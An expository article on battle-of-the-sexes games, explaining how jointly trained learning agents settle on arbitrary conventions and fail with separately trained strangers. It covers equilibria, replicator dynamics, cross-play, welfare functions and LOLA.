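# Self-play conventions in battle-of-the-sexes games and miscoordination with strangers

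## The battle-of-the-sexes game, self-play and strangers

In a battle-of-the-sexes game, two players both gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Learning agents that train together usually settle on the same option. The same agents can earn nothing when paired with a partner they did not train with.

Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents to choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Each pair has a Bach fan, which earns more when both pick Bach, and a Stravinsky fan, which earns more when both pick Stravinsky. If they pick different concerts, both earn nothing. By the end of training, the first developer's pair always picks Bach and the second developer's pair always picks Stravinsky. If the Bach fan from the first pair then plays the Stravinsky fan from the second, each picks its own favourite, as it did at the end of training, and both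 score zero. The other two agents also score zero when they play each other, because the Bach fan from the second pair learned to pick Stravinsky and the Stravinsky fan from the first learned to pick Bach.

### Payoffs and equilibria

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced the game in 1957 with a story about a couple choosing between a prize fight and a ballet. Many authors now call it Bach or Stravinsky, which avoids assigning sexes to the players. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the payoffs below for the standard version. The Bach fan's payoff comes first in each cell.

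| | Stravinsky fan picks Bach | Stravinsky fan picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach fan picks Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bach fan picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Two are easy to find in the table. If both players pick Bach, the Bach fan would drop from 3 to 0 by switching and the Stravinsky fan from 2 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true if both pick Stravinsky, with the payoffs reversed.

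The third equilibrium is mixed, meaning that the players randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that the Stravinsky fan picks Bach. The Bach fan then expects $3q$ from Bach and $2(1-q)$ from Stravinsky, and has no objection to randomising only if these are equal, which gives $q = 2/5$. So the Stravinsky fan picks its own favourite with probability 3/5, and by the same calculation so does the Bach fan. They meet at Bach with probability $3/5 \times 2/5 = 6/25$ and at Stravinsky with probability 6/25, so they match 48% of the time. Each earns $3 \times 6/25 + 2 \times 6/25 = 1.2$ on average. (Of the 52% of rounds that go wrong, 36 points are rounds in which both insist and 16 are rounds in which both give way.)

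An average of 1.2 is poor, since even the player who gives way in one of the other two equilibria gets 2. The same is true for other payoffs. If a player's favourite match is worth $a$ and the other match is worth $b$, each player in the mixed equilibrium gets an average of $ab/(a+b)$, which is always less than $b$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) works through the version with payoffs of 2 and 1, where each player averages 2/3 by randomising and would get 1 by giving way.

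So both players should want one of the two pure equilibria, the ones without randomising. But the one-shot game offers no reason to pick either over the other. Swapping both the players and the names of the concerts leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for meeting at Bach is an equally good argument for meeting at Stravinsky. In both equilibria the payoffs add up to 5 and the worse-off player gets 2, so welfare functions (rules that rank joint outcomes by combining the players' payoffs) rank them equally. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a general theory of equilibrium selection, required that a solution not depend on arbitrary labels, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) recount in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Applying that requirement here, and treating the two players alike, leaves only the mixed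 Nash equilibrium, which is worse for both players than either pure one.

People often get around this by using information that is not in the payoffs. Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place, and most chose Grand Central Station. The result is less surprising given that his participants were Yale students, whose train from New Haven would have stopped there, as Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. A shared signal also works. If both players see the same fair coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails, they always match, and each averages $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$. Taking turns over repeated rounds gives the same average. But each player has to expect the other to follow the coin, or to start the rotation at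 the same concert, and the payoffs give them no reason to expect either.

Battle of the sexes is easy to confuse with two similar games. In a pure coordination game, both players get the same payoff from every outcome and are indifferent between the best matches, so they have no conflict over where to meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain by defecting on a partner who cooperates, whereas in battle of the sexes neither player gains from a mismatch.

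The second difference appears in trained agents. Stastny and colleagues used LOLA, a learning algorithm in which each agent takes account of how its partner learns, and then paired agents that had trained separately. Every such pair cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a repeated battle-of-the-sexes game with lopsided payoffs, (4,1) for one match and (2,2) for the other, separate training runs had settled on different matches, so the paired agents failed to coordinate. An algorithm can therefore overcome the temptation to defect without ensuring that separately trained agents choose the same match.

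### Conventions

Each pair of agents in the opening example acquired a convention. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis proposed an analysis of convention that *Convention for One* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy. For Lewis, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to, and prefers that everyone conform provided that nearly everyone else does. There must also be another regularity that could have served instead, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

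Driving on one side of the road is the usual example of a convention. A driver surrounded by people who keep right has every reason to keep right. Keeping left would work as well, as it does in Britain, and hardly anyone minds which side a country uses as long as it uses one. The concertgoers' convention is just as arbitrary and stable, but they do mind which one they have, because one of them gets a point less in every round than under the other convention.

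One clause of Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over all the combinations of actions. The game fits this clause awkwardly because the two fans agree that any match beats any mismatch but disagree about which match is best. Köster and colleagues call this situation conflictual coordination and study it in a simulated world where 24 agents eat berries and can replant them in other colours. A berry of an agent's favourite colour is worth 2 to it and any other berry is worth 1, and berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Every group of agents does better if the whole field turns one colour than if it stays mixed, but each group wants that colour to be its own.

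Common knowledge is a harder condition for trained agents to meet. The berry agents learn by slowly adjusting stored estimates of how much reward each action brings, which is closer to habit than to reasoning about what others know, yet they still form conventions. Some philosophers had already objected that Lewis required too much understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tyler Burge describes an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional because history could have given them a different one. The same reasoning applies to a network that has only ever learned to pick Bach.

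For learning agents, a less demanding definition is enough. A convention is a regular way of choosing among several workable joint outcomes that each player wants to follow as long as the other does. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) makes a similar idea measurable by describing a convention as a collection of mutually compatible strategies, with compatibility judged only by the payoffs from playing the strategies together. Under this definition, one agent can belong to several conventions, much as a bilingual speaker can talk to two communities.

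In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out that a drop in score after a change of partner shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game it operated. This limitation is serious in Hanabi, the game they study, in which players cooperate, see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. It hardly arises in the one-shot concert game, because the whole convention is a single choice that anyone can observe.

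### Self-play, cross-play and zero-shot coordination

A training run is one complete training of a group of agents from one random starting point, or seed. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial settings of the neural networks and the random actions the agents try early on. Two runs with the same code and game can produce agents that behave differently if their seeds differ.

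In its narrower sense, "self-play" means that an agent plays against copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a single agent that controls both players during training and gradually improves both strategies. In its wider sense, the term covers any group of agents that trains together. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses it this way, for agents that all learn jointly and adapt their policies (the rules that turn observations into actions) to one another. Researchers also use the term for testing agents with copies of themselves or with their training partners. Here, "self-play" covers all of these uses.

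Battle of the sexes complicates self-play in the narrower sense because the two seats have different payoffs. Sriraman and colleagues mention a simple fix for such games, which is to assign the agent to a seat at random and let its policy depend on the seat. A single network can then learn to go to Bach whether it plays the Bach fan or the Stravinsky fan. Other researchers keep the roles separate. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained four agents per run on their repeated version of the game, two always as Bach fans and two always as Stravinsky fans. Either way, each agent learns with partners that are learning at the same time.

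A stranger is a partner that the agent never met in training, and cross-play is the test that supplies strangers by putting together agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two players. Write $J(x, y)$ for the expected score when $x$ takes the first seat and $y$ the second, and let run A have produced the pair $(A_1, A_2)$ and run B the pair $(B_1, B_2)$. The cross-play score of the two runs is

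$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)\right].$$

With more runs, the scores fill a square table. The diagonal holds each run's score with its own partners, and the other cells hold the scores with strangers. The gap between self-play and cross-play is the average of the diagonal minus the average of the other cells, and a large gap is a sign of an arbitrary convention. If $J$ is the average of the two players' payoffs, each run in the opening example of the two developers scores 2.5 in self-play. Both terms in the cross-play formula are zero, because both agents insist in one pairing and both give way in the other, so the gap is 2.5.

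Gaps nearly that extreme occur in much bigger games. In Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, Hu and colleagues trained agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play. The same problem occurs in their much simpler lever game, where two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents scored the full point with their own partners and failed entirely with agents from other runs. Treutlein and colleagues describe a higher-stakes version in which robots must swerve to avoid each other. In self-play, each pair learns to swerve either left or right, at random, so robots from different runs would crash half the time.

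Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a stranger without further training or prior agreement on a strategy. Hu and colleagues present it as a problem for designers. In their example, several firms build autonomous vehicles that will have to deal with each other in traffic. The firms must choose a learning method for all of them to use, but they cannot compare driving strategies or agree on anything more specific than the method. "Zero-shot" rules out retraining an agent after it meets its partner, but the agent's policy can still respond to what the partner has just done. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best policies for strangers often establish a convention during the encounter, which is possible in a repeated battle of the sexes but not in a single round.

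Agents trained from another random seed are a fairly mild test of play with strangers, since they share the code and the learning algorithm and differ only in the seed. Wolski and colleagues checked how much using such agents as strangers distorts the results. They trained 176 policies with 22 variants of the code for Other-Play, a method designed to produce agents that can cope with strangers, and dropped the eleven variants whose agents played poorly even with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 points with strangers from the same variant and 4.85 with strangers from a different one, a negligible difference. This is reassuring, but it covers only one training method in one game.

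It was also a game in which the partners share a single reward, like Hanabi and the lever game, and researchers developed the definitions of cross-play and zero-shot coordination around such games. Treutlein and colleagues note that selecting an equilibrium can be harder when the players rank the equilibria differently. Two strangers who have pulled different 1-point levers would be equally happy with either lever on the next try, but after a mismatch at the concert hall, each fan does better if the other is the one who switches.

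## How joint training settles on one player's favourite

Two agents that start out picking a concert at random will nearly always settle on the same one if they train together for long enough. A small imbalance early in training can decide which one. This is easiest to see with the simplest learning rules, where two probabilities describe everything the pair has learned.

### From rewards to equations

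Let $p$ be the probability that the Bach fan picks Bach and $q$ the probability that the Stravinsky fan picks Bach. Suppose each agent follows its rewards in the most direct way: after every round, it makes the action it just took more likely, by an amount proportional to the payoff. If the Bach fan picks Bach and earns $u$, then $p$ rises by $\alpha u(1-p)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. If it picks Stravinsky and earns $u$, then $p$ falls by $\alpha u p$. A payoff of zero changes nothing. (The rule needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so everything in the payoff table has to be divided by 3. This only slows the learning down, and the equations below leave it out.)

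As before, the Bach fan earns $3q$ on average when it picks Bach and $2(1-q)$ when it picks Stravinsky. The expected change in $p$ in one round is therefore

$$\alpha\left[\,p(1-p)\cdot 3q \;-\; (1-p)p\cdot 2(1-q)\,\right] = \alpha\, p(1-p)(5q-2).$$

The same calculation for the Stravinsky fan gives $\alpha\, q(1-q)(5p-3)$. As the step size shrinks, the random ups and downs average out and the pair follows two smooth equations:

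$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(5q-2), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(5p-3).$$

These are replicator equations, which biologists use to describe how the mix of types in a population changes. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that this learning rule follows these equations over any fixed period as the step size goes to zero (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2017) uses the same payoffs, with an opera and a film in place of the concerts, to illustrate games that need a separate set of equations for each player.

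The bracket $5q-2$ is how much more the Bach fan earns on average from picking Bach than from picking Stravinsky. It is positive when the Stravinsky fan picks Bach more than 2/5 of the time. The threshold is higher for the Stravinsky fan, whose bracket is positive only when the Bach fan picks Bach more than 3/5 of the time. The factors $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ make learning slow for an agent that already almost always picks the same option.

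### The line between the two outcomes

On the line $p+q=1$, the two factors $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ are equal and the two brackets cancel:

$$\frac{d(p+q)}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(3-5p)+(5p-3)\right] = 0.$$

So a pair that starts exactly on the line stays on it, and slides along it to $(3/5, 2/5)$, the mixed equilibrium.

To see what happens to pairs that start off the line, it helps to use log-odds. The log-odds of $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero at $p=1/2$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Let $S$ be the log-odds of $p$ plus the log-odds of $q$. The awkward factors drop out and

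$$\frac{dS}{dt} = (5q-2)+(5p-3) = 5(p+q-1).$$

$S$ is positive exactly when $p+q$ is greater than 1. So if $S$ starts positive, it keeps growing, and both agents end up at Bach. If it starts negative, it keeps falling, and both end up at Stravinsky. The table shows two pairs of agents with nearly the same starting point, one on each side of the line $p+q=1$. Each cell gives $p$ and then $q$.

| Time | Start at (0.52, 0.50) | Start at (0.48, 0.50) |
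|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61, 0.46 | 0.53, 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.06, 0.02 |

With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 300 rounds. In both runs, each fan first drifts towards its own favourite. The Bach fan in the right-hand column becomes more likely to pick Bach for a while, but ends up almost never picking it.

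The line's position follows from the symmetry of the game. Swapping the players and the names of the concerts turns $(p,q)$ into $(1-q,1-p)$, which leaves a point unchanged exactly when $p+q=1$. A smooth learning rule that treats the players alike and the concerts alike therefore cannot move a pair off the line. Plain gradient ascent, in which each agent changes its probability in the direction that raises its expected payoff, has the same dividing line as the replicator equations, although the paths on either side differ.

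*Agentic Markets* (2025), a survey of learning agents in markets, analyses gradient ascent in this game. Both matches are strict equilibria, so a player who switches alone does worse, and gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to a match from any nearby pair of strategies. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is its basin of attraction. The survey calculates that, with a step size of 0.05, every start within about 0.63 of the Bach corner $(1,1)$ is guaranteed to end there. The line dividing the two basins is about 0.71 from that corner, so the guarantee covers most of the Bach basin.

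The mixed equilibrium has no such basin. Under replicator equations with one population per player, only strict equilibria attract nearby starting points. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends essentially the same long-run result to a wider family of reinforcement rules. Under some of these rules, play reaches a pure strategy in finite time, whereas under the replicator equations it only approaches one.

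Symmetry fixes the boundary in the concert game and makes it unusually robust, but not every game has the same boundary. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (2016) describes a family of games with three actions per player in which two standard learning rules send almost all starting points to different equilibria.

### How early noise becomes a convention

A pair that starts at exactly $(0.5, 0.5)$ is on the line, so under the smooth equations it would randomise forever. In training it eventually stops, because the agents learn from individual rounds rather than averages.

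Suppose the step size is 0.1, which is large, and both agents happen to pick Bach in the first round. The Bach fan's scaled payoff of 1 raises $p$ to 0.55, and the Stravinsky fan's scaled payoff of 2/3 raises $q$ to 0.533. In the next round the agents meet at Bach with probability 0.293 and at Stravinsky with probability 0.210, so if they match again, the chance that they do so at Bach is 58%. If the first match had been at Stravinsky, the same numbers would favour Stravinsky. Each match makes another match at the same concert more likely, and under this rule $p$ and $q$ don't change in rounds where the agents pick different concerts.

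*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, treats a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, not because it works better than the alternatives. Here the precedent is the accumulated effect of past matches at Bach, each of which raised $p$ and $q$ a little.

Under these equations, the distance from the dividing line grows like $e^{1.2t}$ near the mixed equilibrium, while any displacement along the line decays at the same rate. Making an early imbalance a hundred times smaller therefore delays the outcome by about four units of time but does not prevent it.

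Deliberate exploration works against this growth. In Boltzmann Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and picks better-valued actions more often, and a temperature $\tau$ sets how much randomness remains. According to Garrido-Merchán, the smooth equations for this method contain an extra term that pulls each agent back towards choosing evenly. (They are exact only for a version that updates all the action values at once, and approximate for the ordinary one.) Applied to the concert game, they give

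$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{5(p+q-1)}{\tau} - S.$$

Since $p+q-1$ is never larger in size than $S/4$, $S$ shrinks to zero at any temperature above 5/4, and no convention forms. A little below that temperature, the first term dominates and small imbalances grow. Designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on, so a pair may stay near the mixed equilibrium for a long time and then commit to a concert fairly suddenly, based on whatever imbalance it has at that moment.

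Once a convention has formed, neither agent gains by leaving it. Suppose the pair has settled on Bach, but each agent still tries Stravinsky 5% of the time. The Stravinsky fan earns an average of 1.9 when it goes to Bach and only 0.15 when it goes to Stravinsky, because its partner is rarely there. It would do better by switching only if the Bach fan went to Stravinsky more than 40% of the time, and the Bach fan has even less reason to switch. Both agents try Stravinsky in the same round only about once in 400 rounds, which is far too rare to make up for the rounds in which one of them went alone and earned nothing.

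### Unequal payoffs tilt the odds

In the lopsided game of Stastny and colleagues, with (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky, the equations become

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(6q-2), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(3p-2).$$

At $(0.5, 0.5)$, $p$ rises at a rate of 0.25 and $q$ falls at a rate of 0.125. The Bach fan moves towards its favourite twice as fast as the Stravinsky fan moves towards its own, and the pair ends up at Bach. The quantity $p^2(1-p)/\left[q^2(1-q)^4\right]$ stays constant along any path, which gives the exact new boundary between starting points that lead to Bach and those that lead to Stravinsky. At $p=0.5$ the boundary lies at about $q=0.45$, so the pair would still reach Bach if $q$ started slightly below 0.5. If starting points are spread evenly over the square, about 54% lead to Bach.

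Risk dominance, a standard way of comparing two equilibria, does not predict this tilt. In games where mismatches pay nothing, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the match with the larger product of the two players' payoffs (Hofbauer, *Equilibrium Selection*). Here the products tie, at $4\times1$ and $2\times2$. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, proved that the equilibrium with the largest basin must be either the risk-dominant one or the one that the pair reaches from the centre of the square. Since risk dominance is tied and the pair reaches Bach from the centre, this result suggests that Bach has the largest basin.

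The boundary tilts because the Bach fan's rewards are larger. Halving them turns the game into the ordinary symmetric version with payoffs of 2 and 1. This leaves the Bach fan's incentives unchanged but halves that player's learning speed. The Bach fan is therefore a faster learner in the lopsided game, and rescaling each agent's rewards to a common range would return the boundary to $p+q=1$.

Learning fast is not always an advantage. When training starts from $(0.8, 0.2)$, both agents lean strongly towards their own favourites. The Bach fan, the faster learner, learns sooner that insisting on Bach does not work, so it gives way faster and the pair ends up at Stravinsky.

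Any bias of this kind affects how well strangers coordinate, because it pushes every training run in the same direction. If all runs start close to the centre, the lopsided payoffs can send nearly all of them to Bach, and agents from different runs would then be compatible only because the payoffs happen to be lopsided. The effect is weaker when starting points vary more widely.

### Which convention a pair learns

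Agents with memory that play many rounds can learn conventions that two fixed probabilities cannot describe. A pair might always go to Bach, always go to the favourite of whoever has the first seat, or take turns by switching to the other concert after each meeting.

As long as the Bach fan always has the first seat, a pair that always goes to Bach behaves the same as a pair that goes to the first seat's favourite. If the players trade tastes, so that the Stravinsky fan has the first seat, the first pair still goes to Bach, while the second goes to Stravinsky. But if tastes never changed during training, both rules earned the same rewards, and what the agents do after the trade may depend on accidents of how their networks generalise.

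Taking turns is fairer, but independent learners seldom learn to do it. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), Q-learning agents took turns reliably when they weighted future rewards almost as heavily as present ones (a discount factor above 0.995), used learning rates below 0.5 and trained for more than 100,000 episodes, whereas human players needed about 25. Loss aversion made the agents take turns sooner.

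The details of the learners can also change the outcome. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired a standard learning agent with a simulated human learner that judges payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point. Both remembered the last two rounds of a repeated battle-of-the-sexes game. Under two of the three ways of setting the reference point, the pair ended up choosing each option half the time when the simulated human had the first seat. When the standard agent had the first seat, the pair settled on football. This is a reason not to read too much into the two-number model, in which a settled pair always ends at a single option.

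### Berry colours and group preferences

The berry-planting experiment that Köster and colleagues published in 2020 is still a good example of convention formation in a larger world. It is also a fairly old one, with small networks by current standards. With two groups and two colours, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky, except that agents have to learn how to carry out their choices as well as which choice to make. (Melting Pot later used the same game for some of its tests.)

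The full version has 685 berry plants in five colours, evenly mixed at the start of each episode. Each of the 24 agents sees only a small area around it and has its own neural network, which learns from that agent's experience alone. Besides eating and replanting berries, an agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 200 steps. An episode lasts 8,000 steps, long enough for early replanting to be worthwhile if the others join in.

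The clearest evidence of lock-in comes from episodes that began with every plant yellow. Four equal groups with different tastes learned to leave the field yellow and ate as many berries as the game allows. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they did not turn the field red. So a convention can survive even when every member of the population would prefer another one. The concert game cannot show this, because one player always gets its favourite.

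In a long run from a mixed field, the groups had 11, 5, 4 and 4 members. At first each group planted its own favourite colour. Later the blue group, and then the yellow group, began planting red, the largest group's favourite. Total planting fell over time, probably because the agents were no longer painting over each other's work. Other seeds gave similar results.

Köster and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what decides the colour:

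- **Group size.** Contributions to planting stayed very low until the largest group passed a certain size, and then rose sharply. A large group was necessary for success but did not guarantee it.
- **Strength of preference.** With 16 agents preferring one colour and 8 another, the smaller group could pull the field towards its own colour, but only when its favourite berry was worth very much more to it than other berries.
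- **Salience.** With four equal groups, making one colour brighter on the screen was enough to make it the winner.

The brightness result resembles Schelling's meeting point at Grand Central Station, except that the players don't reason about what others will find obvious. Bright pixels produce larger signals in an image-processing network, which apparently gives the brighter option enough of an early advantage for training to settle on it. Like unequal payoffs, brightness favours the same convention in every run.

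Groups whose members all cared equally did better than groups with a few very keen members. Köster and colleagues had expected the keen members to make it easier for a group to get its colour started.

The agents also stopped well short of a perfect outcome. When the field started mixed, planting towards the leading colour stalled once it covered about 58% of the field, even if all the agents had the same taste. Beyond that point, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. The concert game has no such free-riding, because going to the agreed concert takes no extra effort, so the 58% figure reflects the effort of planting as much as any difficulty in agreeing.

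*Competing Conventions with Costly Acquisition of Information* identifies similar causes in a mathematical model of two groups that prefer to coordinate on different actions. Which outcomes survive in the long run depends on group size, strength of preference, and the cost of finding out which group a partner belongs to. If that cost is too high, agents never find out.

### What the network stores

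A trained policy network stores numerical weights that turn observations into action probabilities. A convention such as "meet at Bach" exists only in what those weights make the agent do, not as a written rule. The networks in the berry experiment also had an LSTM, a component that carries information from one moment to the next, so an agent could in principle keep track of what its partner has been doing. Whether it learns to do so depends on whether that information helped it earn more in training.

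Once a pair has settled on Bach, an agent hardly ever gains by reacting to an unexpected move from its partner. Suppose the Stravinsky fan sees its partner go to Stravinsky. In training, that was almost always a random exploratory move, and the partner returned to Bach in the next round, so the best response was to ignore it and go to Bach again. The same move by a partner from another run would be strong evidence of a different habit, but the agent never met such a partner and was never rewarded for telling the two cases apart. Unexpected moves are also rare late in training, so the agent's behaviour after them may be mostly left over from the early, noisy stage.

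*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) shows how much training partners affect an agent's performance with strangers. The agents played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, across five kitchen layouts with six unfamiliar partners in each. Agents with memory that had trained with partners of varied ability delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Agents with memory that had trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08. Memory helped, but agents used it much better when they had trained with different partners. However, the partners differed in skill, and the players had no conflicting preferences of the kind found in battle-of-the-sexes games.

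Training with varied partners does not always teach agents to adapt to them. In another version of the berry experiment, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. They drew 24 players at random from these 12 for each episode, with repeats allowed, so the majority taste varied between episodes. The agents could have noticed who was present and settled on a different colour each time, but they did not learn to do so. One plausible reason is that a single agent gains little from spotting the new majority unless many others change colour at the same time, whereas a cook who adjusts to a slow partner gets more soup straight away.

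## What happens when separately trained agents meet

When agents from different training runs play together, how well they score depends on how the runs split between the two conventions. Suppose a developer trains five pairs on the concert game. Runs 1 to 4 settle on Bach and run 5 settles on Stravinsky. In the cross-play matrix below, the Bach fan comes from the row's run and the Stravinsky fan from the column's run. Each cell gives the average of their two payoffs.

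| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Run 2** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Run 3** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Run 4** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Run 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The diagonal shows self-play, where every run scores 2.5. Of the 20 other cells, 12 also hold 2.5 and 8 hold 0, so the cross-play average is 1.5, which is 1 below the self-play score. The zeros in the last column occur when both agents insist on their own favourite, and those in the bottom row occur when both give way.

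With many runs, only the share $s$ that settled on Bach matters. Two runs drawn at random agree with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$, so the cross-play average is 2.5 times that. If half the runs settle on Bach, the average falls from 2.5 in self-play to 1.25 in cross-play. If 80% do, it falls to 1.7. (The five-run matrix gives 1.5 because a run never meets itself off the diagonal, which matters less as the number of runs grows.)

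A small sample can miss the gap. If 80% of runs settle on Bach, five runs will all settle on the same concert about a third of the time, and the matrix will show no gap. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and they warn that a test needs enough seeds to catch all of them. Cells that share a run are also not independent. In one of their code variants, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weak agents, and 18 of the 28 possible pairings include at least one of those runs. For their error estimates, they therefore used each run in only one pairing per variant.

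A small gap also doesn't prove that agents coordinate well. Agents that randomise as in the mixed equilibrium earn 1.2 with both their own partners and strangers, so their gap is zero. But they do slightly worse with strangers than agents from runs that split evenly between the two concerts.

If every run has reached a Nash equilibrium, strangers cannot earn more on average than agents trained together. Suppose the Bach fan from run A plays the Stravinsky fan from run B. This Bach fan cannot earn more than run B's own Bach fan earns with the same partner, because otherwise run B's Bach fan could have gained by switching to the same strategy. Likewise, the Stravinsky fan cannot earn more than run A's own Stravinsky fan does. The same limits apply when the other two agents play each other, so the strangers' total earnings cannot exceed those of the original pairs. Agents that have not reached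 an equilibrium can do better with strangers. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different language models often negotiated more efficiently than pairs of the same model when their goals conflicted.

### Welfare functions and normative disagreement

In the symmetric concert game, only chance determines whether a run settles on Bach or Stravinsky. In the asymmetric version, with payoffs of (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky, there is a reasonable argument for each. The table uses three common welfare functions to compare both players choosing Bach, both choosing Stravinsky, and both following a fair coin that they can see.

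| | Bach | Stravinsky | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Sum (utilitarian) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product (Nash) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Maximising the sum of the payoffs selects Bach, maximising the minimum selects Stravinsky, and maximising the product selects a fair coin flip between the two. If the players go to Bach with probability $\lambda$, their average payoffs are $2+2\lambda$ and $2-\lambda$, and the product $4+2\lambda-2\lambda^2$ is largest at $\lambda=1/2$. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both players the same fraction of their maximum payoff, also selects the fair coin here, since each player then gets three quarters of its maximum.

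Part of the disagreement is about whether the players' payoffs are measured in comparable units. Halving the Bach fan's payoffs makes the game symmetric without changing anyone's incentives, but the options then tie on the sum, and the coin becomes the best option by the minimum. The coin is still best under the product and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because rescaling one player's payoffs does not change which option they select. Anyone who uses the sum or the minimum has to believe that a point for one player is comparable with a point for the other.

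Welfare functions can still rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two matches have payoffs of (15,10) and (1,11). The Stravinsky fan prefers the second match by one point, but no welfare function that treats the players alike would choose it. They argue that in a symmetric game, a fair coin toss between the matches satisfies every impartial welfare function. Disagreement between reasonable rules becomes a problem when the game is asymmetric, and no rule is generally accepted. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) still compares four of them because fairness depends on the context.

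Suppose one company trains its agents to maximise the sum of the players' payoffs and another trains its agents to protect the worse-off player. Their agents will go to different concerts. This is normative disagreement, in which agents follow different but individually defensible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. More training by either company would not remove it.

### LOLA and amTFT

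Stastny and colleagues tested two algorithms that researchers had designed to make selfish agents cooperate. One of them, LOLA, comes from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. An ordinary learner changes its policy in the direction that raises its payoff against the partner's current policy. A LOLA learner also considers how its own change will affect the partner's next learning step. If each policy is a single number, $\theta_1$ for the learner and $\theta_2$ for the partner, with expected payoffs $V_1$ and $V_2$, the update is

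$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\left[\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the learner's step size and $\eta$ is the step size it assumes for its partner. The second derivative measures how much a change in $\theta_1$ would change the partner's next step, and $\partial V_1/\partial\theta_2$ measures how much a change in the partner's parameters would affect the learner's value $V_1$.

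LOLA agents take into account how their behavior affects what their partner learns, which makes it worthwhile to reward cooperation and punish defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents a memory of one round and payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the payoff for constant mutual defection.

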